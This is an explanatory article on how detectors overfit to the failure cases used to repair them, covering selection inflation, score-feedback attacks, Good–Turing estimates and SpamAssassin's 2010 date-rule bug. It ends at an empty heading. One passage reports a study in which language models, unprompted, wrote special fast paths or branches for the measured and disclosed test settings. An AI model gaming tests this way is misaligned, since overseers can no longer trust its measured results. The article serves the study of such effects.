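# Overfitting a detector to the failure cases used to build it

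## What it means to overfit a detector to its own failure cases

A detector is a set of rules or a trained classifier that decides whether an input belongs to a target class, such as spam, hate speech or fake video. The people who build a detector usually improve it by collecting inputs it got wrong, rewriting the rules or retraining the classifier until it classifies them correctly, and scoring the new version on the same inputs. They repeat this process, and the score tends to rise each round. Overfitting to the failure cases means that this rise overstates how much the detector has improved on inputs they did not collect.

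It is sensible to fix a detector's mistakes and then retest it on them. Software engineers do much the same when they fix a reported bug and turn the reported case into a test that every later version must pass. Passing that test shows that one known fault is gone. Builders go wrong when they treat the detector's score on their collected mistakes as a forecast of how it will do on new inputs.

### Cases and measures

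Suppose a company runs its spam filter over 1,000 messages whose true labels it knows, with these invented results:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate mail | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The filter missed 20 spam messages and blocked 45 legitimate ones. Once the builders record these 65 mistakes, they are the filter's failure cases. Suppose 12 of the missed messages are advertisements in Portuguese, which passed because the filter's word lists are in English. Those 12 form a failure type, which is a group of failure cases that share one cause, so that one good fix would repair them all.

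Recall is the share of target cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of non-target cases that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are targets, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / (0.80 + 0.64), or about 0.71. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a filter that flagged every message would have perfect recall but a poor F1.

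Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of positive cases. If we run the same filter on 100 spam messages and 9,900 legitimate ones, recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, but the filter blocks 495 legitimate messages, so precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24.

Many detectors give each input a score and flag those above a threshold. The four measures above are each calculated at a single threshold, whereas AUC ("area under the curve") covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a random target case scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A detector can keep a high AUC on new data even when the threshold its builders chose on old data is too high or too low for the new data.

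The choice of cases matters more than the choice of measure when checking for this kind of overfitting. Development cases are all the cases that the builders looked at, trained on or scored against while making changes. Held-out cases come from the same collection, but the builders set them aside and make no changes based on them. Fresh cases are ones that the builders gather after freezing the detector, or take from a source that is new to it. An improvement transfers if it also appears on cases that the builders did not use to make changes.

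Whether cases are held out or development cases depends on how the builders use them, not on the file's name. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how this goes wrong in machine-learning competitions. Once a team changes its model because of an earlier score on the held-out data, the model depends on those data, and the usual reason for trusting the score no longer applies. The public score can then keep rising while true performance stays the same. This inflation is called adaptive overfitting.

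### A list of failures as a target

Economists described a version of this problem half a century ago. Charles Goodhart wrote "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first paper to refer to what became Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the original formulation: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

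Both wordings apply to a fixed list of failures. The 20 missed spam messages begin as a small sample of everything the filter misses. Among filters whose builders have never seen the list, one that catches 15 of the 20 probably catches more spam in general than one that catches five. This statistical regularity weakens once builders pick changes because they raise the count, since a change can do that while affecting only these 20 messages. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the same argument about AI benchmarks, where the score, under pressure, "increasingly measures the optimization process itself".

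Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen, and only one of them needs an opponent. Their simplest, the regressional effect, follows from a one-line model:

measure = goal + random noise

When builders try many changes and keep the one that scores highest, they select partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's true quality is predictably lower than its score. This happens with every imperfect measure, though the inflation can be slight, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) often found that it was. In the extremal effect, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The causal effect includes manipulating the measure directly. For example, a builder who pastes the 12 Portuguese messages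 into a blocklist raises the score without making the filter better at recognizing other Portuguese spam. The adversarial effect comes from another party with its own aims.

An automated version of the loop can overfit even with no opponent. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model revised the program, a test harness timed it on a fixed group of settings, and the new version replaced the old one only if it scored better. The harness ran one held-out setting at the very end and never included the result in the feedback. Nobody had asked the models to game the test, but of 53 final programs that beat their starting point on the measured settings, 16 (30%) failed to carry the gain over to the held-out one. One was about eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings and 10% slower on the held-out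 one, because the model had written a fast path for the measured case alone.

These were programs to be made faster rather than detectors, and a program can check directly which setting it is running under. Hand-written rules can be similarly specific, since a rule can match one exact phrase. Gallego also traced two of the 16 failures to hardware that was already at its limit on the held-out setting. A gain that does not transfer is therefore a reason to look for overfitting, but it can have other causes.

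### What a repair should achieve

To say that a fix has failed, one needs a statement of what it was for. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, give a formal one. Let F be the failures that the builders have observed, F<sub>U</sub> the failures of the same types that they have not observed, and B a set of benchmark cases on which the model must keep a given level of accuracy. A good repair uses information from F to

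- correct the decisions on F,
- correct the decisions on F<sub>U</sub> as well, and
- keep the accuracy on B.

As an example of a failure type, Tanno and colleagues describe an image classifier that fails on one picture with a certain level of random noise and so may fail on every picture with that much noise. The set of unobserved failures can be very large, even infinite, while F contains only the failures someone happened to collect. They call a repair method efficient if a small F is enough for the fix to generalise.

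The Portuguese spam example shows why all three conditions matter. A blocklist of the 12 known messages meets the condition on F but fails on F<sub>U</sub>. A rule that blocks all mail in Portuguese does well on both, but makes the filter useless for anyone who receives legitimate mail in Portuguese. A proper set of Portuguese spam terms might satisfy all three conditions. All three fixes score the same in the basic loop, 12 out of 12, so the score can't be used to choose between them. A list made up only of missed spam also measures only recall, so a filter that flags everything gets a perfect score.

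Some researchers include the missing checks. *Data-Centric Debugging* (Singla, Chegini and colleagues, 2022) starts from a small sample of images that a classifier gets wrong, finds similar-looking images in a large pool and trains the classifier on those. It then scores the classifier on held-out failures and requires it to keep its performance on the original test set. The method did 9.45% better on the held-out failures than other methods that also kept that performance. Because those failures were held out, the result is evidence about F<sub>U</sub>, which a score on the original sample could not be.

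### Three parts of a drop in score

When a detector does worse on fresh cases than on development cases, reuse of the development cases is only one possible reason. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a drop into three parts. They write it with error rates, but it works equally well with recall or accuracy. Call the score that a detector would get on every case in a population its true score there. Then:

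development score − fresh score
= (development score − true score on the development population)
+ (true score on the development population − true score on the fresh population)
+ (true score on the fresh population − fresh score)

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. Its use lies in what each bracket contains.

Adaptive overfitting appears in the first bracket, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. If the builders had never used the development cases to make changes, this gap would come only from chance in which cases were sampled. Each change they choose by its score on those cases can widen the gap, and training directly on the cases is the extreme form of adaptive overfitting.

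The second bracket is distribution shift, a difference in kind or frequency between the development cases and the cases met later. The collection may have been too narrow from the start, as when a company gathers its spam from one English-speaking office, or it may have been representative when the builders made it and the world has changed since. The equation does not separate these two causes, but the origin of the fresh cases sometimes does. A shift in cases from the same period but another source suggests that the collection was too narrow, while a shift in later cases from the same source suggests that the world has changed.

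The third bracket is sampling noise. It is small with 10,000 fresh cases, where Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval at no more than one percentage point either way. Lists of failures are usually far shorter. If a detector catches 80 of 100 fresh cases, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%, which is wide enough to hide a real improvement or to make chance variation look like one.

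Suppose recall is 95% on the development cases, 85% across the population they came from, 70% across the population the fresh cases came from, and 72% on the fresh cases themselves. Reuse lowers recall by 10 points and distribution shift by another 15, while a lucky fresh sample raises it by 2, for a total drop of 23 points. The builders see only the 95% and the 72%. If they blame the whole drop on reuse, they will guard their test set more strictly when they should have collected more varied mail.

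Recht and colleagues see no clear way to separate the effects of reuse from those of distribution shift for a single detector, so they compare many models. Later models have usually been tuned more times against the same test cases, so if reuse is to blame, they should improve on the old cases but improve little or not at all on new ones. If the gains carry over in full, distribution shift is the more likely cause, and this is what they concluded for the image classifiers they tested. They acknowledge that the comparison would not reveal the effect of reuse if it accounted for about the same drop in every model's score.

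Both recall figures in the subtraction also need to come from the same kind of spam. The original detector scores zero on the list of failures because the builders chose examples it got wrong, so the gap between recall on that list and recall on ordinary incoming spam measures nothing useful. A fair comparison requires running the original detector on new material, collecting what it misses, and scoring the repaired version on those misses.

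For each of the later cases, from spam rules to deception detectors, we explain the lost performance in terms of adaptive overfitting, distribution shift and sampling noise. Where the evidence allows, we also distinguish distribution shift caused by narrow data collection from shift caused by changes in the world.

### Neighbouring problems

Ordinary overfitting happens during training, when a classifier with many adjustable parameters fits accidents of its training examples. A held-out set exposes this because the classifier does worse there. Adaptive overfitting makes the held-out set unreliable, because people or programs use results on that set to choose changes to the detector. It can affect even a list of hand-written rules, which involves no training. The two often occur together, as when builders retrain a classifier on its failures and then rescore it on the same cases, which makes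 the result a training score.

Leakage means that test cases, or facts about them, reach the detector's training data or its builders when they were supposed to stay hidden. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out setting, and in four cases the models wrote a special branch for it and passed the final check. When he removed the disclosure and reran the tasks, those branches disappeared. The fixing loop can leak information even without such a disclosure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that repeated evaluation and tuning can fit a model to a benchmark without direct contamination, because developers learn about the benchmark from their scores.

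An opponent who changes behaviour to avoid detection is another separate problem, although people often invoke Goodhart's law for it. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to clean historical data and publishes it, and people then alter their own data, at some cost, to get a more favourable prediction. In their simplest case, the error this causes equals the sum of the formula's squared coefficients divided by a cost parameter, because people gain more from faking a feature when the formula gives it more weight. The error would appear even if the statistician had fitted the formula perfectly and never reused a test case.

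For a spam filter, this is distribution shift that the filter itself causes once it is in use. Overfitting to failure cases doesn't require spammers to react to the filter. Even if no spammer ever learned that the filter existed, its score on the 20 collected messages could still be too high.

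## How fixes raise the score without improving the detector

Builders can raise a detector's score on reused cases by picking the luckiest of many versions, by letting earlier scores guide later changes, or by writing repairs that cover little beyond the collected failures. Simple statistics can give a rough size for each effect. The calculations below assume that new inputs come from the same population as the collected ones, which rules out distribution shift. The resulting drop in score on new inputs belongs to the adaptivity gap, the part of a drop that Recht and colleagues attribute to reuse.

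### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a detector classifies 80% of all inputs correctly and its builders score it on a random sample of 200 cases. It will get about 160 right, give or take some luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

Suppose the builders make 100 variants by moving a threshold, adding a rule or retraining from different random starting values. None of these changes helps or hurts, so every variant is still right 80% of the time. The builders score all 100 on the same 200 cases and keep the best.

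Chance scores roughly follow a bell curve, so each variant has a 1% chance of landing more than 2.33 standard errors above its true accuracy, which here means above 86.6%. Among 100 variants, one on average will do so. The expected score of the winner comes from the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard bell curve:

M(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)<sup>N−1</sup> dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral combines the chance that one variant lands at x with the chance that the other N − 1 all land lower, and the factor N is there because any of them could be the winner. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated M as 2.25 for 50 draws and 3.04 for 500. For 100 draws, a short formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation,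 and probability density function*, (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>, gives 2.50. We should therefore expect the winner to score

80% + 2.50 × 2.83 points ≈ 87%.

The builders see a gain of seven points, but on new inputs the winner is right 80% of the time, the same as the version they started from. Many textbooks approximate M as √(2 ln N), which would put the winner's measured score at 88.6%. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against this approximation unless N is enormous, because it is too high.

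The same calculation for other numbers of variants and cases gives these expected winning scores, all for variants whose true accuracy is 80%:

| Variants tried | Best score on 200 cases | Best score on 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.4% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| 500 | 88.6% | 82.7% |

Trying 10 variants inflates the score more than half as much as trying 100. Using ten times as many test cases cuts the inflation to about a third, so builders can reduce it more by enlarging the test set than by trying fewer variants.

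These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. In practice, variants of a single detector tend to fail on many of the same cases, which shrinks the effect. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the highest score is expected to be about 82% instead of 87%.

The example also assumes that no variant is really better than another. If true accuracy instead varies between variants with a standard deviation of one point, the scores have a combined standard deviation of √(2.83² + 1²) = 3.0 points, and real differences account for only a ninth of the variance. The best of 100 variants scores about 87.5%, but its expected true accuracy is 80.8%. Picking the top scorer is still better than picking at random, but the builders would believe they had gained 7.5 points when they had gained 0.8.

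Even a detector with one adjustable number can be overfitted. Doctors screen for depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which a patient screens positive if their total reaches a cutoff. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants and treated the pool as the whole population. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, and in each sample they chose the cutoff with the highest sum of recall and specificity (the share of people without depression who screen negative). They compared each sample's figures at its chosen cutoff with the pool's figures at the pool's best cutoff.

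Recall was too high by an average of 6.4 points in samples of 100 people, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point. The larger error in recall makes sense because only about 10% of the pool had major depression. A sample of 100 has about ten cases, so detecting one more by luck raises recall by ten points. Small samples are normal in this field. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 depression screening studies, where the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression.

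Builders of learned detectors have many more choices of this kind, such as the type of model, its settings, the random seed and when to stop training. A team that saves a copy of the detector after every hour of training and ships the one with the best test score is selecting from many variants, even if nobody thinks of it as an experiment.

### Letting earlier scores guide the next version

Builders can do much more damage if they combine variants according to their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this for machine-learning contests, where entrants submit predicted labels for a set of cases and get back only a score. An entrant who knows nothing about the task can proceed as follows:

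1. Write k lists of random yes-or-no guesses, with one guess per case.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep each list that scores above 50%, and reverse every answer in each list that scores below 50%, so that a list with 48% right becomes one with 52% right.
4. For each case, take the answer that most of the lists give.

In Blum and Hardt's own version, the entrant discards the low-scoring lists. Reversing those lists instead extracts more information from the same scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) goes further by weighting each list according to its score.

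A single list's accuracy on n cases varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and its average distance from 50% is about 0.4/√n. After step 3, every list has an accuracy of at least 50% on these cases, so each list is right on any one of the reused cases with a probability of about 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

That edge is tiny, but the vote enlarges it. Out of k votes on one case, the expected number of right votes exceeds half by 0.4k/√n, while chance moves the number by about √k/2. The lead grows in proportion to k and the chance variation only in proportion to √k, so the lead, measured in standard deviations, is 0.8√(k/n). The majority is then right with probability

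Φ(0.8√(k/n)) ≈ 1/2 + 0.32√(k/n), when k is small compared with n.

Accuracy on the reused cases therefore rises by an amount of order √(k/n). True accuracy stays at 50%, because the lists are still coin tosses on a new case, and the scores that decided which lists to reverse did not depend on that case.

With 1,000 cases and 101 lists, the average list gets about 513 cases right after the reversals. On a single case, an average of 51.8 of the 101 votes are right, compared with 50.5 for pure guessing, and the standard deviation is 5.0. This lead over guessing is a quarter of a standard deviation, which makes the majority right on about 60% of the cases. Discarding the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them would leave about half as many votes and give a score of about 57%. With 401 lists and reversals, the score is about 69%.

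Choosing the best list, as in the calculation for selection, raises the score much less than a vote does. On 1,000 cases, the best of 101 random lists scores about 54% and the best of 1,001 about 55%, whereas a vote of 1,001 lists scores about 79%. Feldman and colleagues generalize this contrast. If k variants are fixed before anyone sees a score, the error in their scores on n cases is at most of order √(log k / n), but if scores can influence later variants, the error can reach order √(k/n), which grows far faster with k. The random lists do not depend on any score, so using feedback once, in the final vote, is enough to cause the difference.

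Blum and Hardt ran the procedure on a simulated contest with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score improved strongly with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. They also proved that the procedure works when the contest organiser rounds the scores, as long as the rounding error is at most 1/√n. For 4,000 cases, that limit is 1.6 percentage points, so reporting scores in whole percentage points would not have prevented the inflation.

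Detectors are more exposed to this than many other classifiers because they choose between only two labels. Feldman and colleagues found that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels, so two-label problems are the easiest to overfit. They also suggest counting only the hard-to-classify cases in n, because anyone with a decent model already knows the answers to the rest. A test set of 1,000 messages might contain only 100 hard cases, while a list of recorded failures consists mostly of them.

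Suppose the builder replaces each random list with a weak rule of thumb, such as "a subject line of more than six words suggests spam". The four steps are the same: the builder adds the rule, checks the score, reverses the rule if the score fell, and lets all the rules vote by adding up points. Rules with no real connection to spam will raise the score just as the random lists did, but the builder can think of a reason for each rule and so has little cause for suspicion.

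*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who seems careful. Her data are 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 features of random noise and a random label. She trains on half of the examples and holds out the other half. She looks for features that correlate with the label in the training half, then checks them on the held-out half. She accepts a feature only if its correlation has the same sign in both halves and exceeds one standard deviation of chance variation in each. Her classifier adds up the accepted features, each with a weight of +1 or −1.

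With 500 features, this classifier scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A useless feature has a 16% chance of exceeding one standard deviation in a given direction, so its chance of passing the confirmation step by doing so in the same direction in both halves is 2 × 0.16², or about 5%. Of 10,000 useless features, about 500 pass. Each agrees slightly with the held-out labels by chance, and the classifier adds up these chance agreements. The analyst then tests her classifier on the same held-out half, so this test cannot expose the problem.

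Google Research points to the same danger outside contests, in the internal benchmarks companies use to test improvements before deploying them. Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout, and Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder. Both methods release scores in a way that limits the inflation.

### Repairs that fit only the collected failures

Selection and feedback can inflate a detector's score even if its builders never look at any of the cases. If they also inspect the cases and write a fix for each failure they find, the score can become perfect while much of the problem remains.

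Suppose a detector misses 20% of its targets, and its builders collect 100 of these misses at random. The misses fall into 60 types of failure. Forty-five types appear once each, and the other 15 account for the remaining 55 misses. The builders repair the detector until it catches all 100.

How well the repaired detector does on new targets depends on two numbers that the score doesn't contain. One is the share of future misses that belong to types outside the collection. The other is how much of each collected type the repairs cover. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good during the Second World War, supplies the first:

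share of future misses that belong to unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / misses collected = 45 / 100 = 45%.

Of the 100 misses collected, 45 are the only one of their type. A miss picked at random from the collection therefore has a 45% chance of being a type that does not appear among the other 99. The next miss to arrive will be compared with 100 earlier misses instead of 99, which makes little difference, so the chance that its type is new should also be about 45%.

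To confirm this with algebra, suppose a type makes up a share p of all misses. The chance that it has not turned up after n misses is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so it contributes p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> to the expected unseen share. It turns up exactly once with probability np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. Adding these probabilities over all types and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate. This equals the expected unseen share after n − 1 misses, which is almost the same as the share after n. We don't need to know how many types exist or how common each one is.

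If the builders fully fix every type of failure they have seen, they eliminate 55% of future misses, and the detector still misses 0.20 × 0.45 = 9% of its targets. If their fixes catch only half of the future cases of each seen type, it misses 0.20 × (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5) = 14.5%.

| Repair | Collected misses now caught | Targets missed in future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 20% |
| Only the exact cases collected | 100 of 100 | 20% |
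| Half of each seen type | 100 of 100 | 14.5% |
| All of each seen type | 100 of 100 | 9% |

The third row is possible because the builders check each repair against the examples they have, so the repair always covers those, even if it misses other cases. In hand-written rules, a narrow repair is often an exception or a pattern that copies the details of one example, like the blocklist of Portuguese messages.

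A learned model can overfit in the same way. Retraining on the 100 misses adjusts the weights until the model labels them correctly, and a flexible model can achieve this by changing its answer only for inputs that closely resemble them. A builder can spot an over-specific rule by reading it but can seldom spot the same problem by inspecting weights, so the builder has to test the model on other cases of the same type.

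The Good–Turing estimate is also rough at this sample size. If five of the 60 types appeared exactly twice, the standard error of the 45% estimate would be about six points, so the unseen share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 57%. Even if every seen type were completely repaired, the detector would still miss about 7% to 11% of targets.

Larger samples can make the method very stable. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Here, a type is a path that an input takes through the code. In a test of an image-processing library, after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, each of 447 paths had been taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would open a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After a day it was less than one in a million. An estimate based on the gap between recent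 discoveries varied by more than a factor of 10,000 in the first 24 hours, while the Good–Turing estimate changed smoothly.

The method requires the collected misses to be a random sample of the misses the detector will make in future. *STADS* compares a fuzzer that can generate only certain inputs to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh, and limits every estimate to what the fuzzer can reach. Similarly, misses reported by English-speaking users of a spam filter can't be used to estimate how much Portuguese spam gets through.

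The sampling method must also stay the same. In the image-library test, a related formula predicted that the share of code the fuzzer had run would rise from 70.5% at ten minutes to 71.7% at fifteen. It rose to 83.3%, because the fuzzer had adapted its inputs to what it had already found. People who collect failures also adapt, for example by searching for more cases like one they found interesting. They may also delete duplicates, and a list with only one example of each type would give an estimated unseen share of 100%, whatever the true share.

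The builders must also decide what counts as one type. The estimate can range from zero, if they put all the misses into one type, to 100%, if they treat every miss as its own type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how strongly the answer depends on this choice, using 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 groups. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. With the same data spread over more groups, a larger share of the probability fell on groups with too few examples.

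Grouping misses by failure type is right for repairs, but builders often have to guess which misses share a fix before they have written it. If they group together misses that need different fixes, their estimate of the unseen share will be too low.

### When fixing real failures does help

In the worked example, repairing 100 real mistakes usually does improve the detector. Complete repair of the seen types raises recall from 80% to 91%, and half repair raises it to 85.5%. Only the builder who memorised the exact cases gained nothing, and even that builder would gain if the same inputs came back, as copies of a mass mailing do.

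If the repairs do no harm elsewhere, the gain is

gain in recall = miss rate × share of misses in seen types × share of each type that the repair covers.

With the numbers above, this is 0.20 × 0.55 × 1 = 11 points for complete repair and 5.5 points for half repair. Fixing failures therefore helps most when a few causes account for most of the misses and each fix addresses a cause. For example, if a spam filter can't decode a common type of attachment and so misses all the spam inside it, one correction repairs every such case, including those nobody reported.

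Fixing a rare type raises recall much less than fixing a common one. The reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate can also be used to estimate what share of future misses will come from the types seen once. If five types appeared twice, they account for ten of the 100 misses, and removing any one of those ten leaves its type appearing exactly once among the other 99. The next miss therefore has about a 10% chance of belonging to one of the 45 types seen once, and a 45% chance of belonging to one of the 15 types seen more often. Fully fixing the 15 recurring types would raise recall by nine points. Fully fixing the other 45 would add two points, though it accounts for three quarters of the work and nearly half of the rise in the score on the list.

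Those 45 repairs could even make the detector worse. Suppose it is a spam filter, and each repair is a new rule that wrongly flags one legitimate message in 1,000. In a batch of 100 spam messages and 900 legitimate ones, the rules would catch two more spam messages but block nearly 40 more legitimate ones. The list of missed spam does not include these errors, so the objection holds only if the repairs also preserve the detector's accuracy on other cases, as Tanno and colleagues require.

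Collecting new failures after each repair avoids scoring the detector on the old list, but it doesn't guarantee steady progress. Once the builders have fully repaired every type of failure they have seen, the next 100 misses will all come from types missing from the first collection, which tend to be rarer. Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar cycle, called dynamic benchmarks, in which people search for inputs that fool the current model and the builders then fit a new model to the results. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress in this cycle can stall after a few rounds.

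## SpamAssassin: hand-written rules scored on a collection of old mail

The calculations above assumed that new inputs resemble the collected ones. That assumption failed at least twice for SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that volunteers maintain under the Apache Software Foundation, and the developers discussed both failures in public. They had fitted the filter to a large collection of sorted mail, and the fit looked excellent on held-out messages. But the fitting gave high scores to a rule that began to penalise nearly all legitimate mail on 1 January 2010, and to three rules that misfired on mail in Japanese.

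### How rules get their points

SpamAssassin applies hundreds of hand-written rules to each message. A rule might look for a phrase in the subject line or check whether the sending server is on a public blocklist. Each matching rule adds points to the message's total, or subtracts them if it detects a sign of legitimate mail. By default, the filter treats a message as spam if its total reaches 5.0.

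SpamAssassin classifies a message by its total score, so the right number of points for one rule depends on all the others. Its developers contrast this with a virus scanner, where each signature works independently, so adding one doesn't affect the rest. A new spam rule can push messages across the 5.0 threshold, so the developers have to rebalance the whole set.

SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes how the project scores its rules. About 15 volunteers sort their own mail by hand into spam and legitimate messages, run every rule over it, and send in logs of which rules matched which message. Together the logs cover about a million messages. A program then searches for the scores that put as many of these messages as possible on the correct side of the spam threshold. Administrators can switch off the network lookups, the Bayesian classifier (which learns from mail that people have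 already sorted), or both, so the program repeats the search for each of the four configurations and gives each rule four scores.

The first such program was a genetic algorithm. It starts with candidate score sets, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the ones that classify the mail best. Around version 3.0.0, the project switched to a perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusts the scores in small steps to reduce errors. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) reports that the perceptron took about 15 seconds to run, compared with several hours for the genetic algorithm.

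The developers switched back to the genetic algorithm for version 3.2.0, released in May 2007, and used it again for 3.3.0. SpamAssassin's *3.2.0 rescoring*, a discussion from February 2007, records that the perceptron was giving many rules either zero or the most points allowed. Justin Mason, one of the developers, revived the genetic algorithm. With the Bayesian classifier but no network lookups, it missed 3.3% of held-out spam, compared with 5.5% for his best perceptron run, and produced fewer false positives.

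### A rule with an expiry date

The rule FH_DATE_PAST_20XX in SpamAssassin 3.2.0 was meant to catch messages whose date was "grossly in the future". It searched the Date header for "20" followed by a digit from 1 to 9 and then any digit, so it matched every year from 2010 to 2099. In early 2007 such a date was a good sign of spam, because hardly any legitimate messages carried one. The rule was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected cases but not in general.

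The rule set already contained a sound version of the same idea. DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX compares the Date header with the time at which a server received the message, and matches if the date is more than 96 hours ahead. The genetic algorithm gave points to both:

| Tests switched on | Points for the fixed-year rule | Points for the 96-hour rule | Points left before 5.0 if the fixed-year rule matches |
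|---|---|---|---|
| Neither network nor Bayesian | 2.075 | 3.899 | 2.9 |
| Network only | 3.384 | 3.899 | 1.6 |
| Bayesian only | 3.554 | 2.598 | 1.4 |
| Both | 3.188 | 1.439 | 1.8 |

With the Bayesian classifier on, the flawed 2010 rule had a higher score than the sound 96-hour rule. Nothing in the 2007 mail would have led the algorithm to favor the sound rule. The flawed rule may even have matched less legitimate mail, since a message from a computer whose clock runs a week fast would trigger the 96-hour rule but not the 2010 rule.

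These scores come from SpamAssassin's *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, a bug report that began as a complaint about double counting. In November 2008 Lee Maguire pointed out the larger problem that the rule would start to match legitimate mail in 14 months. He recommended an early fix because many people never update the rules that come with their operating system. In mid-2009 Mason changed the pattern in the development version to start at 2020, but he forgot to copy the change to the 3.2 release that people were using.

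On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match practically all incoming mail. Mason reported in *SAY2K10 Doh* (jmason.ie, 2010) that the extra 3.5 points lowered the effective threshold from 5.0 to 1.5, and that the false positive rate over the first 13 hours of the year was 2%. In *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*, O'Shea (2010) told users of versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 to update immediately and said the corrected rule was released at about 19:00 UTC that day.

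A rule that matched nearly everything blocked only 2% of legitimate mail because most legitimate messages score far below the threshold. In the project's 2009 scoring runs with all tests on, legitimate messages averaged below zero. The rule pushed only those that would otherwise have scored between 1.5 and 5.0 over the threshold. Even so, 2% was a large increase. When the developers scored version 3.2.0, the false positive rate on held-out mail had ranged from 0.06% to 0.70%, depending on the configuration.

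The increase was distribution shift. Only the year had changed, not spammers' behaviour. Reusing the collection was not to blame, because testing on more mail from early 2007 would have confirmed that the rule worked.

### Moving the boundary to 2020

The emergency repair was the fix Mason had already written, which made the rule match years from 2020 onwards. In that day's bug report, SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010), Per Jessen objected that this workaround would "come back and bite again in 10 years". Another participant replied that the project had years to find a better fix, and someone later called the change a "short-term band-aid".

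By the standard of Tanno and colleagues, the repair corrected the observed failures and, until the end of 2019, every unobserved failure of the same type, meaning any other legitimate message with a correct date. After that it would correct none of them, because the rule still compared a message's date with a fixed year instead of the time the message arrived. The repair was a reasonable way to stop the damage within hours, but it would have passed a test suite of mail from January 2010 even though the underlying fault remained.

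The scoring program could not detect the remaining flaw either. On 16 December 2009, the development version of the rule already started at the year 2020, but its four scores still ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 points. A date in 2020 was a sign of spam in mail from 2009, just as a date in 2010 had been in mail from 2007.

In SpamAssassin's *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules* (2010), contributor Adam Katz looked for a lasting fix by testing several rules that compare a message's date with its time of receipt. The rule for dates in the distant future matched 0.24% of spam and only 0.0004% of legitimate mail, so the original idea was sound once the rule took the current date into account. The developers removed FH_DATE_PAST_20XX from the development version and, when they closed the report in 2015, noted that they no longer published the rule.

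Some users had trouble even with the short-term repair. One administrator still saw 3.188 points added to every message after installing the corrected rules on 9 January. A developer suggested looking for an old copy of the rule in a third-party rule file, but the administrator found that he had been restarting the wrong program.

### Rules that misfired on Japanese mail

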